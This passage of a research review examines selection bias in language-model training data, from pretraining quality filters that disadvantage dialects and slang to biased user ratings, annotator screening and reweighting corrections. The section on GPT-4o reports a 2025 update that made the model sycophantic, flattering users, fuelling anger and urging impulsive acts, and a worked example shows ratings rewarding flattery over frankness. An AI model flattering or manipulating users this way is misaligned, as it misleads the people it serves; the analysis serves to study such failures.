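Welbl and colleagues come closer to testing that, because they filtered the pretraining text itself. They report that lowering the toxicity scores made their models worse at predicting text, disproportionately for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that filtering can harm a model's performance on a dialect. However, they filtered for toxicity, and a quality filter might have different effects.

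A newer study, *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), points to quality filters. It collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing more than 500 terms of queer slang, mostly from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. It measured how well models predict these sentences in bits per byte, which is the total surprise in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. A lower value means better prediction.

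A later version of the paper applies this measure to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the Dolma dataset. For each common term, the team compared the model's bits per byte with the scores that Dolma's own filters gave to the sentences. Quality scores correlated negatively with bits per byte, so the model was worse at predicting slang in sentences that the quality filter scored low. The paper says at one point that filtering out low-quality examples leads to lower bits per byte, but this appears to be a slip, since lower bits per byte would mean better predictions. Toxicity scores did not correlate significantly with bits per byte.

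The correlation does not show that the filter caused the poor predictions. An unusual phrase can both lower a quality score and be hard to predict, even for a model trained on unfiltered text. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the same model on unfiltered data and check whether its predictions improve most for the low-scoring terms.

Veloso and colleagues compared models with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 corpora. Models trained on corpora that included a Common Crawl mixture generally predicted slang better than those trained on corpora that included FineWeb, but the strictness of filtering was not the only difference between these corpora. For all 25 corpora, the models were worse at predicting slang from African American and Latin American communities than slang with no recorded ethnic origin.

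Keeping more text about a group may also make models more prejudiced. The models that were better at queer slang tended to show more prejudice on a separate test, perhaps because much of the relevant text was hostile or written by outsiders. The correlation was modest (−0.34), and its uncertainty range included zero. When the team trained a model further on about 2,700 of their own harmless sentences, it became better at the slang and less prejudiced.

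In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used pairs of texts with the same meaning to look for differences between African American English and standard American English throughout the making of a language model.

| What Yang compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens needed per word | 0.07 more for African American English |
| Loss in nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters | 0.56 nats higher for African American English |
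| Scores from ten reward models | Preference varied with the task and the model |
| Accuracy on reasoning problems | 3.1 percentage points lower for African American English |

A difference of 0.56 nats means perplexity was about 75% higher. Accuracy also fell more than it did from spelling errors or from translating the problems into other languages, neither of which lowered it by more than 1.2 points.

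Yang also examined gradients, the changes that a training text would make to a model's parameters. The gradients for the African American English and standard versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text had about the same effect as changing the dialect.

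Finding differences at every stage doesn't rule out filtering as their only cause. Developers fit tokenizers to a body of text and usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so a shortage of African American English in the original text could affect all the later stages. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't show when the differences arise.

A better reason to doubt that filters are the main cause is that African American English was already rare in the text that reached the blocklist, as the audit of C4 showed. Splitting words into single characters did not consistently reduce the difference in accuracy either, which suggests that the way models divide words is not the main cause.

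Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by training one model on a crawl and another on the part that passes a quality filter, then comparing their loss on Yang's paired texts. If the gap in loss between the two varieties were wider for the filtered model, the filter would be responsible for the increase. None of these experiments made that comparison for a quality filter.

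## Selection in user feedback and paid preference judgements

The judgements that developers collect on a model's answers after pretraining can be a biased sample because developers choose which answers people can compare, most users never rate anything, and developers discard some of the ratings they receive.

### How comparisons train a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of preference data in which a user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source.

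When a developer fits a reward model to such choices, only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not affect the fit. If 60 of 100 judges prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. If 90 prefer A, it is ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20.

In the simplest reward model, a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, so

r_A − r_B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …,

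where a₁ and b₁ are the two answers' values for the first feature and w₁ is its weight. If both answers have the same value for a feature, its term is zero and the comparison gives no information about how much people care about it. Suppose a lupus patient would like advice that mentions her faith. If none of the answers on offer does, her choice can't show this, however carefully she makes it.

### Preferences that similar answers hide

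In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests with four answers each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the team prepared the other three to express different values. Some sets of answers ranged from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and others from economic and physical security to self-expression.

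People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range of values in the models' answers.

Developers usually get answers to compare by sampling the same model several times or sampling several models. When the team sampled four answers from one model, only 15% of the sets on average included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%.

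The team then tested whether more varied answers help a model learn a preference. A GPT-4o judge picked the most traditional answer in each set, and the team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on those choices. When the sets came from repeated sampling of one model, the trained model's answer was more traditional than the original model's in 49% of comparisons, no better than chance. Sets from 21 different models raised this to 56%, and the deliberately varied sets raised it to 81%. Because the same GPT-4o judge picked the answers and scored the results, the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn but doesn't show that the model learned what people want.

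Many participants were also happy with the usual kind of answer. They chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The main analysis leaves these choices out, so it covers only cases where people preferred one of the other prepared answers, and it probably overstates how many people are dissatisfied with the usual answers.

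Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries.

### When users choose whether to rate

In 2007 Benjamin Marlin and colleagues demonstrated the bias in voluntary ratings among listeners to Yahoo's music service. They asked listeners to rate randomly selected songs, and compared these ratings with those of songs that listeners had chosen to rate. The random songs received many more low ratings. People tend to play and rate music they expect to like, so voluntary ratings made the music seem more popular than it was.

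Ratings of chatbots may be biased in the opposite direction, because a bad answer gives users a reason to complain. Suppose 1,000 users ask a chatbot about lupus, and their ratings are 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. Each row of this table fits those ratings exactly.

| Users who were satisfied | Satisfied users who rated | Dissatisfied users who rated |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 5% | 17.5% |
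| 80% | 3.75% | 35% |

This is non-ignorable selection, because the chance of rating depends on satisfaction itself. If a dissatisfied user is k times as likely to rate as a satisfied one, then

odds that a user was satisfied = k × thumbs-up / thumbs-down.

The ratings alone can't reveal k, however many the developer collects.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), both of Cisco, propose using outside knowledge to set k. They cite industry surveys in which negative feedback is between 1.5 and 6 times as common as positive feedback. If k were in that range, between 39% and 72% of the lupus users would have been satisfied. This range is wide but excludes both the 30% from the raw ratings and the 80% in the last row.

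They tested the idea on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a satisfied user, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They then simulated users who rated only some of the answers. Response rates differed by topic, and they varied how much more often dissatisfied users left ratings. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true rate, in percentage points.

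| Maximum value of k in the simulation | Plain average of ratings | Reweighted by topic | Bayesian model with outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results show 2.5 to 43, so the abstract seems to be missing a decimal point. The difference matters because the correction made the estimate worse when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, since it adjusted for a bias that wasn't there.

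When dissatisfied users rated more often, reweighting by topic helped only a little, because much of the bias was then within topics. Four other Bayesian models, which used no outside information about response rates, were off by 22 to 33 points when the maximum k was 10. One overestimated satisfaction and the other three underestimated it.

The model with outside knowledge also did not understate its uncertainty. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 simulations, although they were typically about 40 points wide.

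The test was favourable to the method in several ways. The simulation gave satisfied users an average response rate of 7%, and the model's outside knowledge was centred on exactly 7%, a value that a real developer would not know so precisely. The test used GPT-4's scores as the truth instead of real users' opinions. The method also dropped 49% of the answers because their prompts did not fit into any topic, so the results cover only common kinds of request.

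Choosing k for a real chatbot is harder. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest dividing the number of thumbs-down by the number of thumbs-up, which gives the right k if half of the users are satisfied. But putting that value into the formula above gives odds of 1, or 50% satisfaction, whatever the ratings are. They reply that the model allows for a wide range of values around this k, and they advise developers to set it once and not change it. Later changes in the ratings could then show whether the chatbot was improving, but the estimate of its initial quality would depend heavily on the assumption that half of the users are satisfied. To check the estimate, they recommend having people judge a small sample of conversations. A random sample would avoid the problem of voluntary ratings, although a judge may not know whether the original user was satisfied.

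### When biased ratings change the ranking

A reward model needs to rank answers correctly, so an error in average satisfaction may not matter. If k is the same for every kind of answer, it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. But k may differ between kinds of answer, which could make the ranking wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives frank answers to 1,000 lupus patients and flattering answers to another 1,000. The frank answers satisfy 60% of the patients who get them, and the flattering ones satisfy 50%. Of the satisfied patients, 5% leave a rating, as do 5% of those who dislike a flattering answer, but 20% of those who dislike a frank answer leave one because they are annoyed. The frank answers therefore get 30 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, or 27% positive, while the flattering ones get 25 of each, or 50% positive. A reward model trained on these ratings would score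 flattering answers higher, even though frank answers satisfied more patients.

If patients who disliked flattery had also rated answers 20% of the time, only 20% of the ratings for flattering answers would have been positive, and frank answers would still have been rated higher.

### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

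Users' ratings contributed to sycophancy in an update to GPT‑4o. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because it did well with users in A/B tests.

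This explanation concerns what OpenAI rewarded and how heavily, not which users chose to rate. The same thing could have happened if every user had rated every answer, because people may enjoy flattering advice when they read it and regret following it later. Correcting for missing ratings would not solve that problem.

Selection may have made the problem worse, as in the example of frank and flattering answers above, but the case provides no direct evidence that it did. OpenAI could test this by asking a random sample of users for ratings and checking whether they like flattery as much as the users who rate without being asked.

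### Votes from the public

The French government's compar:IA service lets anyone enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues report in *compar:IA* (2026) that the service had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Each vote covers a whole conversation, which can contain several prompts, so these figures don't give the share of conversations that received a vote.

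Voting is unpaid and voluntary, and Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection affects the results. Schools and universities use the service widely, which may explain why science and education make up 32% of prompt topics, while health makes up 3%. Users don't need an account, which makes it easier to take part, but it also means researchers have no record of users' age or background to help them correct an imbalance.

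The team also removes whole conversations, including their votes, if a language model detects personal data in them. This excludes about 5% of conversations. A patient who describes her own lupus is probably more likely to have her vote removed than a student who asks what lupus is. The rule is meant to protect privacy, but it may make the published preferences less representative of people who ask for personal advice.

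### How developers screen paid annotators

Developers can avoid voluntary feedback by paying people to judge every answer they see. But some annotators click carelessly to earn money faster, and others let an AI answer for them. Eckman and colleagues describe milder shortcuts, such as picking the first acceptable option. Developers therefore test their annotators and discard the work of those who fail.

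Zhang and colleagues screened annotators for Community Alignment in two ways. They gave them attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the request. If the request was for a school science essay, for example, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The team removed annotators who failed two or more of these tests during training. It also asked annotators to explain their choices in writing, and removed those who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. In total it removed more than 350 people, about a tenth of the number in the final dataset.

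These tests may also have removed people with genuine opinions. All annotators had to write their explanations in English, including those who judged answers in Hindi, Italian, French or Portuguese. An Italian with a clear preference but weak written English could have received low marks. The company that recruited the annotators had already screened them for English, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the dataset may not represent places where people speak no English. Annotators over 55 also found the software difficult and needed help by video call, so some of their work was late or incomplete.

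Other projects use gold questions, to which the researchers already know the answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a dataset of offensive tweets in which each batch of 40 questions contained five checks: one attention test, two repeated questions and two gold questions about tweets that the researchers thought everyone would rate the same way. The researchers discarded batches with two or more wrong answers, which made up 12% of the data. Using only clear-cut tweets as gold questions makes researchers less likely to discard work because a rater holds an unusual but sincere view.

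The risk is greater if the gold answers are debatable. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a dataset whose creators removed annotators who matched the gold answers less than 70% of the time. Such a filter tests competence when the task is factual, but when the task is to judge what is offensive or helpful, it could partly test whether annotators share the researchers' views.

### How many of the removed people were careless?

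*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, included three attention checks in every 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two of them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 annotators given checks with four options each, 750 fail a check 5% of the time, 200 struggle with the software and fail 20% of the time, and 50 click at random and fail 75% of the time.

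| Annotators | Number | Chance of removal | Expected number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 750 | 0.7% | 5 |
| Struggling with the software | 200 | 10% | 21 |
| Clicking at random | 50 | 84% | 42 |

With these invented failure rates, the rule removes most of the random clickers, but 26 of the 68 people it removes were giving real opinions. If the people who struggle are mostly older, the remaining judgements will come from a younger group. Surveys have a similar problem, since young and less educated people fail attention checks more often.

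Keeping every annotator's work would also cause bias. The same study told annotators not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who selected or copied the text. If many annotators passed their work to the same chatbot, the dataset would repeat that chatbot's preferences, and removing their work would make the dataset more representative of people's preferences.

Some projects review suspicious cases by hand. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate how harmful AI-generated images were. Choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times triggered a warning, because someone who always gave that answer would pass the attention checks, which used harmless images. But a person who sincerely finds few images harmful would trigger the same warning. The researchers therefore considered comments, response times and whether mistakes on the checks were reasonable before deciding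 whether a rater's work was poor.

Stricter screening removes more careless votes, but it may also leave too few votes to train on. In experiments with simulated users, *Users as Annotators* (2025) kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and found that the best cutoff depends on how attentive the users are overall.

### What happens when developers drop split votes

Developers may also ask several people to judge the same pair of answers and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Suppose that, after careful thought, 60% of people prefer a frank answer about lupus and 40% prefer a gentle one. A developer collects 1,000 such pairs and assigns judges to each at random.

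| Rule | Pairs kept | Share of kept pairs that favour frankness | Difference in reward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge per pair | 1,000 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Three judges, all must agree | 280 | 77% | 1.22 |
| Five judges, at least four must agree | 424 | 79% | 1.35 |
| Five judges, all must agree | 88 | 88% | 2.03 |
| Ten judges, all must agree | 6 | 98% | 4.05 |

If 60% of people prefer frankness and 40% prefer gentleness, keeping only the comparisons on which ten judges agree makes the preference for frankness look nearly unanimous. With n judges, the chance that all of them prefer frankness is 0.6ⁿ, and the chance that all prefer gentleness is 0.4ⁿ. The odds in favour of frankness among the kept comparisons are 1.5ⁿ, which multiplies the difference in reward scores by n. A model trained on these comparisons would learn that frankness is almost always better.

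The rule also removes contested questions more often than uncontested ones. If 95% of people prefer the same answer, five judges will all agree on 77% of pairs, compared with 9% of the pairs about frankness. The reward model would learn mostly from questions that hardly anyone disagrees about.

Researchers use several rules to remove items on which annotators disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on the better answer. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) asked people to score explanations and dropped those whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25. An explanation that four people scored 2, 2, 4 and 4 would stay, but one scored 2, 2, 5 and 5 would be dropped.

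Dropping ties has a similar but smaller effect. About 26% of the judgements in one version of MultiPref, a public preference dataset, are ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) left these out of both training and testing. If 50 of 100 judges preferred A, 24 preferred B and 26 had no preference, dropping the ties would give A 68% of the votes, while splitting them equally would give A 63%.

### Careless mistakes and real disagreement

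The usual defence of agreement filtering is that most disagreement comes from mistakes. If 80% of judges clicked at random and the other 20% all preferred frankness, the judgements would split about 60:40 in favour of frankness, because half of the random clicks would also go to it. In that case, requiring agreement would bring the data closer to what attentive people think.

The votes look the same whether judges really disagree or click at random, but asking each judge the same question again can distinguish the two. Nearly all judges will repeat their answer if the disagreement is real, compared with only about 60% if 80% of them are clicking at random.

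Some evidence suggests that disagreements on factual tasks come more often from mistakes than from ambiguity. *QA-Align* (2021), which had trained workers match statements with the same meaning in different texts, reports that most disagreements arose because someone had missed a match. The rest came from real ambiguity. This was an informal observation, and it is weak evidence about matters of taste.

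*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to a direct test on preference data. It used two reward models to keep or reverse recorded preferences, then had people check the results. The checkers agreed with 86% of the preferences kept and 92% of those reversed, which is good evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, at least by the checkers' standards. But when one older reward model was the filter, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals, not much better than chance. A poor filter would therefore have replaced many good labels with bad ones.

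Even the 92% figure can't show that the filter preserved minority views. If most of the checkers shared the majority's preference, they would approve of reversing a vote whether it was a mistake or a sincere minority view.

Other research suggests that disagreement can be the most useful part of the data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trained reward models to represent particular minorities. Starting from a general reward model, it kept only the minority's judgements that disagreed with that model, between a third and a half of that minority's judgements. The paper reports that this made training 1.7 to 2.8 times as data-efficient. If those judgements had been mostly mistakes, they should not have helped a model learn what the minority wanted.

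Some developers remove disagreement on purpose. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) presents a training method for image generators that reduces the influence of minority labels, whether they come from mistakes or from differences in taste. This is reasonable if the developer only wants to learn the target population's majority preference, but a poor choice if the model is supposed to serve the minority too.

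None of these studies measures what share of discarded preference judgements came from carelessness rather than sincere disagreement. Community Alignment could help measure the effect of discarding them, because at least ten people judged the answers to 2,582 of its prompts. Researchers could train one reward model on all the votes and another on only the prompts where people agreed, then test which better predicts how new judges' votes split.

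### Who would remain if developers required annotator details

Checking whether screening removed a particular group requires a record of who the annotators were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers publish this information. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025.

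| Detail reported about annotators | Tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 1,064 | 40% |
| Country of residence | 371 | 14% |
| Gender | 165 | 6% |
| Age | 144 | 5% |
| Country of origin | 60 | 2% |
| Political orientation | 15 | 0.6% |

The figure for education is probably too high, because the researchers told the language model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. On a test set of other papers, the model's answers matched those agreed on by humans about 80% of the time overall and 97% for age and gender. The researchers chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation, so reporting may be even rarer in other papers.

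About a quarter of the 2,667 tasks had some reported filtering or quality control after collection. Among crowdsourced tasks, this was more common for subjective and social topics (72%) than for others (62.5%), so filtering seems more common where disagreement is more likely to be sincere. Only 14 tasks kept the full spread of opinions as the final label.

Commercial developers can disclose even less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' papers, found no information in Google's Gemini papers about how the company screened its annotators or whether it filtered their preferences.

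Keeping only the tasks that document annotators' ages would leave 144 of the 2,667, and 138 of those date from 2022 or later. Requiring political orientation as well would leave at most 15. The remaining tasks would also tend to come from projects that built datasets, because these reported more about their methods than projects that evaluated models.

The requirement could also exclude individual annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues praise a 2023 study of online abuse for its thorough reporting, but one of its 14 annotators declined to give a nationality. A rule that kept only complete records would drop that person's work, and people who guard their privacy may have different views from others on what a chatbot should ask or reveal.

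If the rule were applied to whole datasets, it would keep Community Alignment, whose paid annotators all gave details about themselves and knew some English. It would exclude all 250,000 votes from compar:IA, because the French service chose not to ask its users who they were.

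## How well reweighting and other corrections work

The easiest correction is to keep the filter but change how much weight each kept item gets. This assumes that the kept items resemble the dropped ones they represent.

### Inverse-probability weights and post-stratification

An inverse-probability weight is 1 divided by an item's chance of staying. A post with a one-in-ten chance gets a weight of 10, because it stands for itself and nine similar posts that the filter probably dropped. If f is the trait and s is the chance of staying, the estimate of the pool average is

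sum of (f / s) over the kept items ÷ sum of (1 / s) over the kept items.

These are the weights of 2 and 10 that corrected the first lupus example. Calculating them requires knowing the chance that each kept item had of being kept. GPT-3's random filtering rule makes that chance known. A page that scored 0 had a 1 in 512 chance of being kept, so if it was kept, it would get a weight of 512.

Post-stratification requires only the sizes of the groups. Each item gets the weight

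group's share of the target population / group's share of the kept items.

In the lupus example, the weight is 0.60 / 0.88 = 0.68 for institutional documents and 0.40 / 0.12 = 3.4 for the others, the same five-to-one ratio as before. The target can also be a population other than the pool. For example, a developer who knows annotators' ages can weight them to match a census, even if the applicants weren't typical of the country.

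Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. By a common rule of thumb, a weighted sample is as precise as an unweighted sample of (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) items. For the 340 kept documents, that is 1,000² / 5,200, or about 192.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested post-stratification on annotators' judgements. They started with 3,000 tweets that several people had judged offensive or not, and simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive and half were less likely. A representative training set had six judgements per tweet from each half. An unbalanced set had six from the less sensitive half and only three from the more sensitive half. Dividing each half's share of the population by its share of the judgements in the unbalanced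 set gives weights of 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75 for the less sensitive half and 0.5 / 0.33 = 1.5 for the more sensitive half. Each of the three judgements from the more sensitive half should therefore count twice as much as each of the other six, so PAIR duplicates those three.

The team trained RoBERTa models on each set and measured calibration by the average gap between a model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. With unbalanced data, the gap grew as the judgements of the two halves of the population diverged. With the copied judgements, the gap stayed close to that for the representative set. Accuracy on yes-or-no decisions hardly differed between the sets, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias or its correction.

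PAIR did not improve calibration for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. It did help for both hate speech and offensive language on tweets where the annotators were split roughly evenly.

The simulation met the method's main assumption by design. Annotators differed only in which half they belonged to, and the researchers removed judgements at random within each half. Real annotators of the same age and education may still differ in ways that affect whether they take the work. The vaccination surveys had this problem, and one was still off by 17 percentage points after weighting.

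### When weights have no effect

Reweighting cannot restore a group if the filter drops all of its examples, such as all 400 patient posts. A fixed cutoff drops every page that scores below it, so reweighting cannot recover those pages. Groups with very few kept examples are nearly as hard to restore. A weight of 10 can mean training on the same 40 posts ten times, and *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes.

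Reweighting can also lose its effect on large neural networks as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and counted errors on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network classified a picture as a dog. After 1,000 passes through the pictures, most of the weights made no visible difference.

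Weighting training examples matters when a model can't avoid some errors, because the weights affect which errors it makes. This doesn't apply to a large network that can classify every training picture correctly. In experiments with such networks, removing some of the cat or dog pictures changed their answers, and giving the remaining ones more weight did not reverse the change. Filtering out one group's text could also change a model's answers in a way that reweighting would not reverse.

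Later research supports the finding but narrows it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a mathematical explanation, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a replication. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. The network needed 183 training steps to tell the rare digits apart without weights, but learned all four digits by about step 70 with them. In their theoretical model, both methods eventually reach the same result, so weights help only if training stops early.

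Some changes to training help weights keep their effect. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored part of the effect, though the size of the correction then depended on the size of the penalty. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that a different loss function kept weights useful even in networks that fitted their training data perfectly.

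Pretraining is probably less prone to this problem than image classification. Developers usually make only a few passes through the text, and the same opening words can continue in many ways. If 20% of patients call their fatigue manageable and 80% don't, no model can predict every post from its first few words, so weights should still affect the probabilities it learns. PAIR's tweets were similar in that each appeared many times with conflicting labels. The risk is greater when a developer makes many passes through a small dataset.

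None of these studies tested population weights in pretraining. Developers do reweight pretraining text, but usually to improve a model's performance. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes weights that are often chosen by trying out mixtures on small models. *DataFlex* (2026) describes methods that give more weight to text the model predicts poorly. Weights chosen in these ways could make the text less representative.

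### Following up a sample of what was dropped

In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, proposed a way to correct postal surveys without assuming that people who reply resemble people who don't. Researchers post a questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then send interviewers to a random subsample of those who don't reply. They use the subsample's average to estimate the average of everyone who didn't reply, which is the unknown part of Manski's formula.

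In the second lupus example, where reweighting gave 0.58, the filter kept 34% of the documents and dropped 66%. The fatigue was described as manageable in 66% of the kept documents and 42% of the dropped ones. Combining the kept documents with a random sample of the dropped ones would therefore give an estimate of about 0.34 × 0.66 + 0.66 × 0.42 = 0.50, which is correct.

The method needs an answer from nearly everyone in the subsample. This is hard to achieve with people who have already ignored one request, but a dropped web page can't refuse. A developer could apply the method to a filter as follows:

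1. Before filtering, set aside a random slice of the pool and record which stage of the filter, if any, removes each document.
2. Have people label the traits of interest in a sample of kept and dropped documents, without telling them which are which.
3. Train matched models that differ only in their text: one on filtered text and one on the same amount of unfiltered text. A third, trained on filtered text with weights, would show whether reweighting works in pretraining.
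4. Give all the models the same prompts, with and without hints about who is writing, and compare how often the trait appears in their answers.

The labels show how the filter changed the data, and the models show whether that change affected behaviour. The training experiments described earlier, including those in which unfiltered text eventually gave better results, mostly measured benchmark scores and loss, so they tested only part of the models' behaviour.

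The number of documents to label depends on how common the trait is. To compare a share p₁ among dropped documents with a share p₂ among kept ones, a developer needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

documents from each group. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Share among dropped documents | Share among kept documents | Documents to label from each group |
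|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,091 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |

About 1,600 kept and 1,600 discarded documents are enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference in any yes-or-no trait. Sampling the two groups separately is better when the filter is strict, because at DCLM-Baseline's retention rate of 2.1%, a random sample would need about 76,000 documents to include 1,600 kept ones.

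Labelling errors increase the number of documents the developer needs. If labellers get 10% of documents wrong in each direction, a five-point difference shrinks to four, and it needs about 2,450 documents from each group. Checking ten languages separately would take ten times as many.

The same formula gives the number of answers to collect from each model, but models also differ by chance because of the random seed used in training. Suppose that retraining with a new seed typically moves the trait by 2 points. The difference between two single models then has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too large to be confident about a five-point gap. Training five models of each kind would reduce it to 1.3 points. Training is the expensive part of the audit, since each model needs billions of tokens while the labellers need only a few thousand documents.

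### Looser thresholds and separate thresholds

A developer can also reduce the bias by discarding less data. Su and colleagues at Nvidia combined three quality classifiers and gave each page the highest of its three scores. The combination rated 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone. Models trained on this larger selection averaged 59.4% on ten tests, slightly more than the 58.0% to 58.4% for models trained on a single classifier's selection.

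The classifiers select quite different pages. When the team compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with DCLM-Baseline's on one Common Crawl snapshot, only 10% of the pages rated highly by at least one were rated highly by both. Combining classifiers therefore admits a wider range of pages, but it may create collider bias. A page is selected if any one classifier gives it a high score, just as the bell in the earlier example rings if either coin lands heads. Among the selected pages, the traits that different classifiers reward will tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated on the web.

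The team also found that simple rules about length and repetition, together with a perplexity filter, removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Exempting high-scoring pages from these filters raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5% and barely changed the average on the other tests. The lupus post would probably score too low to be exempted.

Looser rules also let in more junk. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset whose developers relaxed their rules to preserve diversity, then added a second filter that removed any page scoring too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. The second filter cut the dataset from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *FLUX* (2026) describes a milder approach that removes bad lines and keeps the rest of the page, unless the removed lines make up more than 5% of it.

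Developers can also rank pages instead of applying a cutoff. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing only clear noise, then sampling each remaining document at a rate based on its score. If the developer recorded those rates and none was zero, inverse-probability weights would be possible again.

Setting a separate threshold for each language or subject prevents a filter from removing most of the text in any one of them. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a different classifier for each language. They kept 10% of documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, so that about 70 billion tokens remained in each language. Models trained on the filtered text generally did better than those trained on the unfiltered text, though the gains were smaller in Arabic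 and Danish.

These rates preserve the amount of text in each language but make the selection uneven. A model might learn French mostly from text that resembles exam questions and instructions, and Danish from a more ordinary mixture. The reference corpora can also differ between languages. In German, one of the collections the team tried consisted mostly of driving-test questions. Using that collection alone gave worse results across the five languages than using no filter.

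### Balancing topics and formats

Topics and formats can serve as the groups for post-stratification. Wettig and colleagues set a share for each combination of topic and format, then applied a quality filter within each one. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of each kind of text.

| Training text | Average on nine tests | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
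| Crawl after basic cleaning | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| Random pages in the mix that FineWeb-Edu's filter selects | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline's filter | 55.1% | 14.0 |
| Random pages in the mix that DCLM-Baseline's filter selects | 52.8% | 12.5 |

Balancing raised the average score for FineWeb-Edu's filter to 56.2%. The filter alone had lowered the score on HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes, from 57.5% to 56.0%. Balancing raised it to 62.5%.

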